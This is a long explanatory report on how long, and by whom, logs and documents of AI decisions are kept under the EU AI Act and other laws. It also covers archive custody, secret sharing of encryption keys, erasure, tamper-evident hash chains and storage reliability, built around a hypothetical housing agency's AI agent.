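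The provider's duty covers only logs under its control. If the agent runs on the agency's own servers, the provider may have no logs to keep. If an outside company operates the gateway and stores its records, it may be unclear whether anyone has to keep them.

*Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a much longer period for documents about the system. For ten years after the system goes on the market, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration that the system conforms to the Act. If the supplier launched the housing agent in 2032, this duty would end in 2042, even if the agency was still using the agent. The documents are for the authorities, so the applicant couldn't simply ask for them. Each member state must decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes. Article 19 has no such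 rule for logs.

The six-month minimum is short even for regulators. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and gave its AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A provider could lawfully have deleted the relevant logs four and a half years before that deadline. The amendments also confirm that bodies protecting fundamental rights can use the authority that supervises the market to get access to records kept under the Act. An equality body that asked about the refusal in October 2035 might find that the log had already been deleted.

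### Postponed start dates

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

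Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A system counts as on the market once the first unit of its type and model has gone on sale, so a company that sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2031 without any duty to log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the housing agency's agent would be subject to the rules in 2035.

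The Commission may also limit several duties for AI in products, including those on logs and documentation, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, so it is not yet known exactly which products will have to meet the six-month minimum.

### AI rules elsewhere

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only developers of the most powerful models. They must publish documents about their models. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act doesn't require them to log individual decisions or to make any record tamper-evident. Its list of violations that can lead to a fine doesn't include failing to keep the unredacted information, so the five-year rule may be hard to enforce. The Act takes effect on 1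 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

An earlier version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, would have been more useful to a later reviewer. It required large developers to keep their safety protocol, the report of a yearly outside audit and details of their safety tests for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The test records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. For a model in use from 2027 to 2034, the developer would have had to keep these records until 2039.

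According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, California's SB-53 requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York's law. Both laws concern catastrophic risks, which New York defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Neither would help someone wrongly refused a flat by an AI agent. California's civil rights rules on employment are closer to that situation. Since October 2025 they have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems and other personnel records for four years.

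Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind that agents are built around, agree to keep each version of their model documentation for ten years after the model's release. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to keep documents showing what they did to make it safe, but the Act itself doesn't set a retention period. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep their network logs for at least six months. The rule predates today's AI systems but applies to the networks they run on.

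| Rule | What to keep | Who keeps it | How long | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems | Provider and deployer | At least 6 months | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality documents | Provider | 10 years from marketing | No specific rule |
| EU code of practice | Model documentation | Developers that sign | 10 years from release | Protection from unintended changes |
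| New York RAISE Act | Unredacted information | Developers of the most powerful models | 5 years | No specific rule |
| California employment rules | Data from automated decisions | Employers | 4 years | No specific rule |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Documents on safety measures | Operators of high-impact AI | No period in the Act | No specific rule |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | Network operators | At least 6 months | General duty to prevent tampering |

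The ten-year periods all apply to documents about a system or model. The longest period in the table for records of what a system did is four years, and it applies only to employment. None of the rules requires an operator to give outsiders a hash or any other way to detect later changes to the records.

### Sectors that expect late harm

Lawmakers have set much longer periods where they knew that harm could take decades to appear. Asbestos, for example, can cause cancer decades after a worker inhales it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances and harmful physical agents for at least 30 years. The rule covers these hazards as a class, so employers don't have to predict which ones will cause disease years later.

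The American rule also lets an employer throw away laboratory worksheets after one year, provided it keeps the measurements, the sampling method, a description of the analysis and a summary of the other background data for the full 30 years. This saves space, but it would fail in a case like the housing refusal, where the error is in the raw query and a summary would hide it.

The EU's clinical trials regulation requires the organisers of a drug trial to archive its master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. The file must remain complete and legible, and every alteration must be traceable. This rule comes closest to what the reviewer in 2050 needs because it combines a long retention period with requirements for the condition of the record.

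EU radiation protection law, which covers nuclear plants, requires employers to keep a worker's radiation records until the worker reaches or would have reached 75, and for at least 30 years after the work with radiation ends. If two workers leave such work in 2035, one aged 30 and the other 60, their employer must keep the younger worker's records until 2080 and the older worker's until 2065.

The 30-year period for an American exposure record starts when the record is made, while the European periods start when the trial or the radiation work ends. Under the AI Act, the period for documentation starts when the product goes on the market, so some or all of it may have passed before the product makes a harmful decision.

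US securities brokers must keep most records for a shorter time, three or six years, but the rules on altering them are strict. Brokers used to have to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023 they have been allowed to use ordinary storage instead, if they keep an audit trail that shows every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, and that lets them recreate the original. This is a useful precedent for AI logs because a regulator accepted editable records on the condition that changes are visible. But the rule doesn't require brokers to anchor the audit trail with outsiders, so a dishonest broker could try to falsify the trail along with the record.

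### A product sold in 2027

A company can face claims over an AI product long after the law lets it delete the logs. The European Union's new law on liability for defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers software, and its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). An injured person can claim without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

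Suppose that in March 2027 a manufacturer launches an AI system that controls the filters at waterworks, and a private water company buys it at once. In June 2028 the system postpones a filter change, and for a year the water contains slightly too much arsenic. Arsenic can cause cancer that appears only decades later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The system goes on the market |
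| 1 June 2028 | It postpones the filter change |
| 1 December 2028 | The log of that decision reaches the age of six months |
| 1 March 2037 | The ordinary ten-year limit on claims ends, as would a duty to keep technical documentation |
| 1 May 2048 | A resident learns that she has cancer and that the filter system may be to blame |
| 1 May 2051 | Her three years for starting a case end |
| 1 March 2052 | The 25-year limit ends |

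Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. The limit rises to 25 years if the person couldn't sue in time because the injury was slow to emerge. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the directive, adds that medical evidence must show that the symptoms were slow to appear. The person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. In this example the log could disappear more than 23 years before the last date for a claim.

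The AI Act would not require this system's logs to be kept for even six months. Water supply is one of the Act's sensitive areas, but the system went on sale before 2 December 2027, so the duty to keep logs would apply only if its design changed significantly. If the water company were a public authority, the deadline would be August 2030, too late to cover a decision made in June 2028.

A significant change to a system's design after December 2027 brings it under the AI Act, and a substantial modification under the liability directive starts a new ten-year or 25-year period for the modified product. The archive therefore needs a dated history of the system's versions.

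The gap is wide for diseases that develop slowly, but it also exists for immediate injuries. If a delivery robot breaks somebody's leg, the injured person can still sue two years later under the three-year limit, but the log may have been deleted eighteen months earlier.

#### Disclosure and the presumption of defect

If the resident sues the manufacturer in 2048, she must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. Under the European Union's directive, the court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is a log with a million lines.

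If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, and the burden of rebutting that presumption falls on the manufacturer. A manufacturer that still has the log in 2048 therefore takes a risk by withholding it.

The manufacturer may be safer deleting the log in 2028. It can then argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything, because the log is no longer at its disposal. The directive doesn't expressly address evidence that a company deleted lawfully, so courts will have to decide how far to accept this argument. The disclosure order also applies only to the opposing party. If the water company kept the log and the resident sues only the manufacturer, she has to rely on national rules to obtain it.

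She has another way to shift the burden. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if she faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that they are likely. The missing log makes it easier to show that proof is difficult but harder to show that a defect is likely. Old water samples or similar failures at other waterworks might be enough to show that. Without such evidence, she could lose a justified claim because nobody kept the log.

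A missing log can also hurt a manufacturer whose product was sound, because it has no evidence left to rebut a presumption against it. Some defences also depend on old records. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence. To prove this in 2048, the manufacturer would need test reports and research from the 2020s. The court also has to judge the product by what people were entitled to expect at the time, and the existence of a better product in 2048 isn't enough to make the old one defective.

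A manufacturer that trusts its product therefore has a reason to keep the logs, while one that has doubts has a reason to delete them as soon as the law allows. A judge can infer little from the deletion, because a company with nothing to hide may also delete its logs after six months to save trouble. Dye's analysis of silence describes the same problem, in which readers can't tell whether a sender ever had any evidence. If the law required companies to keep logs for longer, a missing log would be suspicious.

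The directive would do little for the housing applicant. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not the loss of a flat. She might have a claim if the agent was defective and the refusal had caused her a medically recognised psychological illness. Otherwise she would have to rely on national law, such as the rules on discrimination or the review of official decisions, which may set much shorter deadlines.

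### Reasons for short and long periods

Privacy is the best reason for deleting records early. A housing file contains a person's income, debts and family circumstances, and the agent's reasoning may include a guess about the person's health. EU data protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as their purpose for holding it requires, and Article 19 of the AI Act makes log retention subject to that law.

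In one case the law requires deletion. The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act let providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in a system. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. A reviewer in 2050 therefore couldn't repeat a bias test from 2035 on the same data. The provider could still keep the method and the overall results, much as American employers keep exposure measurements after discarding the worksheets.

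Shorter retention periods also limit the damage from a security breach. If the agency decides 10,000 applications a year and deletes each log after six months, a thief who breaks into the store finds about 5,000 cases, compared with 150,000 if the agency keeps logs for fifteen years. Moving old cases to a separate encrypted archive can reduce the chance of a break-in, but the possible damage still grows with each year of storage.

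Cost is a weaker argument against long retention for most agencies, since fifteen years of text fits on a memory stick. Staff time costs more than storage, because people have to maintain the archive, search it whenever somebody sues and answer requests for access. These costs are a greater burden for a small company with a few hundred cases than for a large provider, so a single long retention period for every AI system would be hard to justify.

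Lawmakers could instead let the period vary with how long the harm takes to appear. A simple rule would add the longest plausible delay to the time allowed for bringing a claim. For the arsenic in the water, that might be 20 years plus 3, or 23. For a delivery robot that can only bump into people, a little over 3 years would usually be enough. For housing refusals, the delay depends on when applicants find out that others with the same income got flats. If that can take 12 years and the limit for claims is 3, the agency should keep its records for 15.

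Nobody knows in advance how long a new kind of harm will take to appear, and a company estimating this for its own product would have an interest in a low figure. Lawmakers could get around both problems by setting one retention period for a whole class of hazards, as the American workplace rule does. The AI Act already sorts high-risk uses into areas such as hiring, water supply and public benefits, so lawmakers could set a period for each area and extend it when evidence of slower harm appears. The first period should err on the long side, because an extension can't bring back logs that operators have already deleted.

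Records containing sensitive personal data could be kept for a shorter period, or at least stored differently. A waterworks log consists mostly of pressures, doses and filter readings, with hardly anything about people, so the privacy objection to keeping it barely applies. Harm from the decisions it records may take decades to appear. The AI Act nevertheless sets the same six-month minimum for that log as for a housing file containing guesses about an applicant's illness.

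## Who holds the archive, who may open it and what must be erased

If the housing agency keeps its 2035 records for fifteen years, it needs a custodian, a body that holds the archive and is responsible for preserving it. The agency may well appoint itself, since it already has the files and knows how to open them. But the reviewer in 2050 will be examining the agency's conduct, and the agency may have closed by then.

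One alternative is an escrow company, which holds material for two parties and releases it under agreed conditions, for example when a software supplier goes bankrupt.

| Custodian | Independence from the agency | Funding | Legal powers | Likely lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | None | Its own budget, where the archive competes with current work | Controls access and deletion | Until a merger or closure |
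| Escrow company | Moderate, since the agency pays it | Fees | Only what the contract grants | Uncertain |
| Regulator | Good, unless it approved the agent | Public budget | Can often demand records | Decades, with reorganisations |
| National archive | Good for a private operator, weaker for a public one | Public budget | Usually a mandate to preserve, but not to investigate | Probably the longest |
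| Bodies in several countries | Best, if nobody controls most of them | Several separate budgets | Differ by country and may conflict | Can survive the loss of a member |

An escrow company is easy to hire, but if the agency closes in 2044 and the fees stop, there may be nobody to enforce the last six years of the contract. The agency could pay in advance and give applicants the right to enforce the contract. A regulator has stronger powers, but in 2050 people may be questioning its decision to let the agent decide cases. A national archive will probably outlast the others, but archivists are selective and may want the allocation rules more than 150,000 case files.

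Using bodies in several countries protects the archive from any one government but creates legal complications. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that encrypted personal data is still personal data. Even an encrypted copy must therefore satisfy EU transfer rules before it goes abroad. The agency could avoid much of this trouble by keeping the encrypted files at home and sending only the daily roots and a part of the key abroad.

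### When a service closes

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sold a database, QLDB, for records that customers needed to verify. It linked blocks of entries with hashes, and AWS's *Replace Amazon QLDB with Amazon Aurora PostgreSQL for audit use cases* calls the resulting immutability and verifiability "unique to Amazon QLDB". The same post recommends moving to Aurora PostgreSQL because AWS ended support for QLDB on 31 July 2025. One customer complained on an AWS forum, in *Why has aws decided to abandon?*, that there was very little time to move.

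Vanhove (2024) of Microsoft, which sells a rival product, pointed out that the recommended replacement for QLDB keeps detailed audit logs but has no cryptographic verification. Customers could therefore keep their records but lose the proof that nobody had altered them. For this reason, the company Noah built its own audit trail when it moved millions of records out of QLDB (Noah, 2025).

Moving a record to a new database usually changes its form, so its old hash no longer matches. An agency that moves its records should export the old log unchanged, with a description of how to compute its hashes. It should also give the final hash to an outsider before the old service closes, and make that hash the first entry of the new log.

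Certificate Transparency logs, the public lists of website certificates, have fared better, largely thanks to volunteers. Let's Encrypt scheduled its 2019 and 2020 logs for permanent deletion on 1 April 2021. In *Retiring Let’s Encrypt Testflume and Oak 2019/2020 CT shards*, Porada (2021) referred users to Google's copies but warned that Google had not guaranteed how long they would last. In January 2026, Google announced that it was switching its copies off (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*).

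By then the old logs also had a place at the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. *Archiving Certificate Transparency Logs* (Valsorda, 2025) had presented tools that pack a log into zip files for upload there. Each file holds up to 16.8 million entries, along with the signed root and the hashes needed to verify that file without the others. A log of 90.8 million entries filled six files, about 66 gigabytes. The Internet Archive kept rejecting the sixth file. Valsorda spent several days tracing the problem to one small piece, and the upload worked after he removed that piece and put it back.

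Volunteers who archive logs may get little notice before a shutdown. On 6 January 2026, the log operator DigiCert announced that it would shut down two logs on 19 January. A volunteer had copied one of them but was struggling with download limits on the other, according to the thread *Nessie 2025 and Yeti 2025 shutdown* (Roos, 2026). In May the company gave nine days' notice for another group, some of which nobody had archived yet. Let's Encrypt gave longer notice for its older type of log. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced in August 2025 that these logs would stop taking entries on 30 November and close the following February.

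An attacker can also exploit a log's closure. Ayer (2022), in *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome*, described someone submitting a fraudulent certificate just before a log shuts down. The log signs a receipt, then disappears before anyone has read the new entry. The certificate could then pass a browser's checks if the attacker forged a second receipt using another log's stolen key. In the same discussion, Jeremy Rowley reported that the retired DigiCert log had briefly come back online to answer some inquiries and had generated a new tree head, which contains the root.

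A log should stop taking entries and publish its last signed root well before it closes, so that outsiders have time to read the final entries and can recognise any later root as suspect. DigiCert left several weeks between the last signed root and the shutdown for the logs it closed in 2026, according to Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*.

If the housing agency anchors its daily root in a public log, it should save the log's signed root, the short Merkle proof and the log's public key on the same day. The agency will then still have the evidence if the public log closes. The case files need more planning, because they are confidential and volunteers can't copy them. The agency has to name a successor custodian in advance and test every year that the successor can open a few files.

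### Splitting the key among five custodians

Whoever holds the key to an encrypted archive decides who can read it, and a single holder might lose the key or misuse it. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several holders. Any group of a chosen size can recover the key together, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the agency wants any three of five custodians to be able to recover the key. The custodians are the agency itself, a court, a tenants' association, the national archive and an archive abroad. A real key is a number of up to 78 digits, but the key in this example is 42. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101, so every result lies between 0 and 100.

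1. A computer picks two random numbers from 0 to 100, here 17 and 29, and forms the formula f(x) = 42 + 17x + 29x².
2. It computes the shares by inserting the numbers 1 to 5 for x. For custodian 2, the result is 42 + 34 + 116 = 192, which leaves a remainder of 91. The five shares are 88, 91, 51, 69 and 44.
3. It sends each custodian one share, then destroys the key and the two random numbers.
4. In 2050 custodians 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares and compute 3 × 88 − 3 × 91 + 51 = 42. Any other three custodians use different multipliers and get the same key.

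This works because three points determine a formula of this kind, and the key is its value at x = 0. With only their two shares, 88 and 91, custodians 1 and 2 can work out only that the third share is the key plus 9. If the key is 0, the third share is 9; if the key is 1, the third share is 10, and so on for all 101 possible keys. Because the computer chose 17 and 29 at random, the two shares give no reason to prefer any of these keys.

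Requiring more shares to open the archive makes theft harder but increases the risk that lost shares will make it unreadable. Suppose each custodian has a 10 per cent chance of losing its share by 2050 and a 10 per cent chance of letting a thief copy it.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 10% | 10% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
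| Any 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| All 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Archive operators who worry more about losing the key than about having it stolen might require only two of the five shares to reconstruct it. The figures assume that the custodians fail independently. If three of them store their shares with the same cloud company, one break-in there is enough to expose the key.

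Three custodians can also block access by refusing to cooperate, since the other two can't recover the key alone. One custodian can disrupt recovery by submitting a false share. If custodian 3 supplies 52 instead of 51, the result is 43 and the archive won't open. A hash of each share, recorded in 2035, would show whose share is wrong.

The computer that creates the shares briefly has the whole key, and no calculation can prove that it didn't save a copy. It would be better for the court, rather than the agency, to run that computer. Secret sharing protects only the key, so the archive still needs several copies of the encrypted files.

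### Opening one case

Once three custodians have combined their shares, anyone who sees the resulting key can read everything it decrypts. The agency should therefore encrypt each case with its own key and use the shared key only to encrypt the list of case keys. To open case 0412, the custodians would combine their shares on an isolated machine that releases only the key for that case.

The applicant should be able to see her own file without persuading three institutions, at least while the agency exists. A researcher comparing refusal rates needs incomes and outcomes but rarely names. Agency staff should have to give a reason for opening an old case, especially during a dispute. Each opening should add a log entry stating who opened which file and why, so that others can audit the custodians too. The rules also have to name someone to decide on requests after the agency no longer exists.

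### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A court can override both access rules and deletion dates. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement. Wang wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, as the law firm Duane Morris recounts in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

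The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and most business customers whose own programs use OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted, which it normally erases within 30 days. The order didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose inputs and outputs OpenAI never stores.

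OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy promises to users. The objection has merit, since a user who had deleted a chat about an illness, for example, had no part in the lawsuit. But OpenAI was the defendant, and the deleted chats might have helped the other side. OpenAI stored the data separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team open it.

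OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended as of 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were.

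In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). In March, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it told the court that it had neither violated a preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search, as Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI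 Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

Whoever is right, the court has to examine the custodian's conduct as well as the evidence, and an independent custodian could have spared it some of that work. The housing agency also can't rely on its model's developer for a second copy, because OpenAI's standard policy is to remove business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days. The agency's deletion software needs to be able to exempt the cases a court names, so that an order about fifty applicants doesn't stop deletion for everyone.

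### Erasure by destroying a key

EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions that include legal claims and archiving in the public interest. The agency may therefore be entitled to refuse some requests, but it will eventually have to erase files. By then, backup tapes in several buildings may hold copies that are laborious to find and edit.

If each case has its own key, the agency can destroy that key instead, and every encrypted copy of the case becomes unreadable at once. This works only if the agency destroys every copy of the key, because an old backup of the list of case keys would let the custodians open the case again. Splitting each case key separately among the five custodians would remove the need for such a list. The shares for 150,000 cases would take only about 24 megabytes, and any three custodians could erase a case by destroying their shares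 of its key.

The EDPB points out that destroying the key keeps the data unintelligible only until someone breaks the encryption algorithm, and that no algorithm can be expected to last indefinitely. If a thief copied the encrypted file in 2036 and the agency destroyed the key in 2040, the thief could still read the file if someone broke the algorithm in 2055. The agency should therefore also delete every encrypted copy it can reach, and rely on key destruction alone only for the copies it can't.

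The EDPB's guidelines concern blockchains, and parts of them don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself. The board still expects its safeguards to be useful for any blockchain with personal data, and most of them also suit the agency's hash chain. It doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply. If the designers didn't provide for deletion, the operator may have to delete the whole chain. According to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026), the board recommends storing no personal data on a chain unless a technical solution guarantees the right retention period.

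Under the guidelines, the data should preferably stay outside the chain, with only a proof of its existence inside. A plain hash of a date of birth is too weak for this, because someone could test all 36,500 or so dates in a century against it. Hashing the date together with a salt, a long random value, prevents this. Once the agency has deleted the date and a 256-bit salt, anyone testing dates would also have to guess the salt from 2^256 possibilities.

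The guidelines don't make clear how far an agency may rely on this. They allow a keyed hash where storage on the chain is necessary, but elsewhere advise against recording hashed personal data there because later erasure requests are hard to satisfy. They also treat the salted hash itself as personal data.

A third method is a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To prove later what the data was, its owner presents the data and a secret number called a witness. If an agency commits to a person's date of birth using a "perfectly hiding" scheme, the commitment fits every possible date equally well. After the agency deletes the date and the witness, even unlimited computing power can't recover the date from the commitment.

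This secrecy weakens the evidence for records that the agency keeps. If the commitment fits every date, a witness also exists for every false date. Finding one is infeasible today, but someone who broke the underlying mathematics could produce a false proof that the agent had used the correct date of birth. The agency would have to renew its proof before anyone broke the mathematics.

### What has to survive a deletion

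Suppose the agency lawfully erases entry 6, the refusal, from the log of eight entries. In a Merkle tree, the reviewer can still verify the other entries by using the hash of entry 6 in place of its text. But in a simple hash chain, the hash of entry 6 depends on both its text and the hash of entry 5. Without the text, the reviewer can't recompute that hash to verify that entry 6 followed entry 5.

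The agency can avoid this by splitting each entry into a header and contents. The header has a number, the hash of the previous header and a salted hash of the contents. The chain links only the headers, so the agency can delete the contents and the salt, and the reviewer can still check every link.

These items have to survive:

- the header of each erased entry, or its hash if the log is a tree;
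- the anchored roots, with the outside signatures and the public keys needed to check them;
- a new entry recording the deletion, with the erased entry's number, the date, the legal ground and the person who authorised it.

No header should identify the applicant. A header that contained "case 0412, refused" would identify them to anyone with an old list of case numbers. It is safer to use a random number and link it to the case in a separate table that the agency can erase. The EDPB describes a similar result for blockchains, in which the remaining record has lost its meaning but people can still use it to verify the other records.

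An agency facing a lawsuit could invent an erasure request and log it as the legal ground for deleting records. To prevent this, the data protection authority or one of the custodians could inspect each request and countersign the deletion.

If the applicant asks for a correction in 2041, the agency should add a new entry with the right date of birth and leave the original query in place. The EDPB accepts this approach in some cases, even though the earlier entry stays visible. Overwriting the wrong date would remove the only evidence of why the agent refused her.

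Other entries can still reveal something about an erased case. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits an agent's authority to the permissions shared by everyone in its chain of delegation, and argues that even partial evidence can set bounds on what a system did. If the order of 6 January 2035 survives and the software enforced it, the reviewer can conclude that the agent didn't decide an application for a four-room flat, but the order wouldn't explain why the agent refused this applicant.

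## Keeping the stored data intact

The custodians may agree to open case 0412 in 2050 and find that the disk holding it failed in 2043. They need a second copy stored elsewhere, and someone has to notice the first loss before the second copy is lost too.

### Ways to lose a file

Silent corruption is harder to notice than a dead disk, which stops responding. A fault in a disk, cable or copying program changes a few bits, and the computer keeps using the file without reporting an error. In the usual text encoding, the digits 1 and 3 differ by a single bit, so one flipped bit can change an applicant's income from 31,000 to 33,000. In a compressed or encrypted file, one wrong bit can make a much larger part unreadable.

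People destroy files on working hardware. An administrator clearing space deletes the wrong folder, and synchronisation software deletes the other copy seconds later. An attacker with the administrator's password can delete every online copy, or encrypt them all and demand a ransom.

Other losses build up over years. If the agency's successor stops paying the bill in 2044, the storage company will eventually wipe the disks. Tapes can also last longer than the machines that read them. Tom's Hardware's *LTO roadmap extends to 365 TB per cartridge* lists ten generations of LTO, a widely used tape format, between 2000 and 2025, about one every three years. At that pace, a tape from 2035 would be about five generations old in 2050. The tenth generation dropped backward compatibility, so its drives can't read older tapes.

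### Failure rates in a large fleet

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published failure figures for its hard drives since 2013. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026. Those drives ran for a total of 31.6 million days, or about 86,400 years, which gives a yearly failure rate of 1.73 per cent. The rate for the whole of 2025 was 1.36 per cent, according to TechRadar's *These are officially the most reliable HDDs around*.

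If the housing agency kept three disks for fifteen years, and each had a constant yearly failure rate of 1.73 per cent, the chance that at least one would fail is 54 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because disks wear out. The three worst models in Doyle's figures failed at yearly rates of 7.6 to 9.3 per cent and had average ages of five and a half to eight and a half years. But age doesn't explain all the variation, since the oldest model, at nine and a half years on average, failed at only 2.5 per cent, while a one-year-old Seagate model failed at 3.3 per cent. No model in the fleet comes close to an average age of fifteen years, so the agency can't use these figures to predict how a disk from 2035 would behave in 2050.

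Backblaze (2026) stresses that its failure rates reflect people actively managing risk. Its disks are under constant supervision, so a disk that sits in a cupboard for years may fail more or less often.

The figures also don't capture silent corruption. Backblaze's software records a failure when a drive that was present the day before is missing, so a drive that stays online and returns wrong data doesn't count. Manufacturers publish error rates for reading. Fujifilm claims one wrong bit in 10^20 for its newest tape and says this is about 100,000 times better than typical enterprise disks, according to TechRadar's *40TB LTO-10 tapes quietly go on sale for $494*. That implies about one error in 10^15 bits for a disk, or one for every 125 terabytes read.

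The housing agency's fifteen years of text and scanned papers come to only about 0.3 terabytes, so reading the whole archive would run into such an error about once in 400 attempts. A provider reading 1,500 terabytes would expect twelve errors. These ratings generally cover only errors that the drive can't correct, and they leave out errors caused by faulty cables, memory and software, so an archive can measure its own corruption only by checking its files.

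### Copying, checking, repairing and migrating

A custodian that wants files to last has to repeat the same work for as long as it keeps them.

1. Copy the files to several places, and read each copy back before deleting the original. Backblaze admits that it has probably under-reported drives that fail on their first day, because its software can't count them. A new disk is therefore a poor place for the only copy.
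2. At least once a year, read every file in full and compare its hash with the one in the 2035 log. Opening a few files isn't enough, since corruption may affect a file that nobody has opened for a decade.
3. If a copy is damaged, replace it from one whose hash matches, and log the repair. The software must check the source first, or it may copy the damage over the last good version.
4. Before the equipment becomes obsolete, copy everything to a new medium and check it again. Moving a file to another medium leaves its bytes unchanged, so the old hash still matches.

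Reading everything also gives the custodian an opportunity to compute new hashes with a stronger algorithm.

LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", has run a version of this cycle for many years. It began at Stanford University's libraries as a way for libraries to preserve the electronic journals they subscribe to. Each library keeps a copy on its own machine. Every so often, a machine starts a vote on a piece of content by sending the others a random number. Each of them hashes that number together with its copy and returns the result. The number changes every time, so a machine that has lost the file can't answer with a hash it saved earlier.

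If a clear majority disagrees with the machine that called the vote, that machine fetches a good copy from one of the others. If the result is close, the software alerts a person. The software also limits how fast votes can happen, so an attacker who controls a few machines can't quickly corrupt the rest.

The housing agency has less need for a majority than the libraries do, because it can use the 2035 hash it anchored with outsiders to recognise one intact copy even if the other four are damaged. Random numbers are still useful, though. A court that holds a copy could send the national archive a random number every year and check the answer, which the archive couldn't get right if it had lost the file. These checks work on encrypted copies, so nobody needs the key.

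Automatic repair can undo a lawful erasure. If the agency deletes an applicant's file and one custodian isn't told, the repair software treats that custodian's copy as the good one and restores the file everywhere. The agency has to send each deletion entry to all the custodians, and their software has to check for a deletion entry before it restores a missing file.

### Three copies and a shared cause

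Suppose the agency keeps three copies, each with a 2 per cent chance of being lost in any year, which is slightly worse than Backblaze's recent rate for a single disk. The custodians check once a year and replace any lost copies. The archive is lost only if all three copies are lost in the same year. If the losses are independent, the chance of that each year is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 8 in a million. Over 30 years, the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000008)^30, or about 0.02 per cent.

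A single event could also destroy every copy at once. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.999^30, or about 3 per cent.

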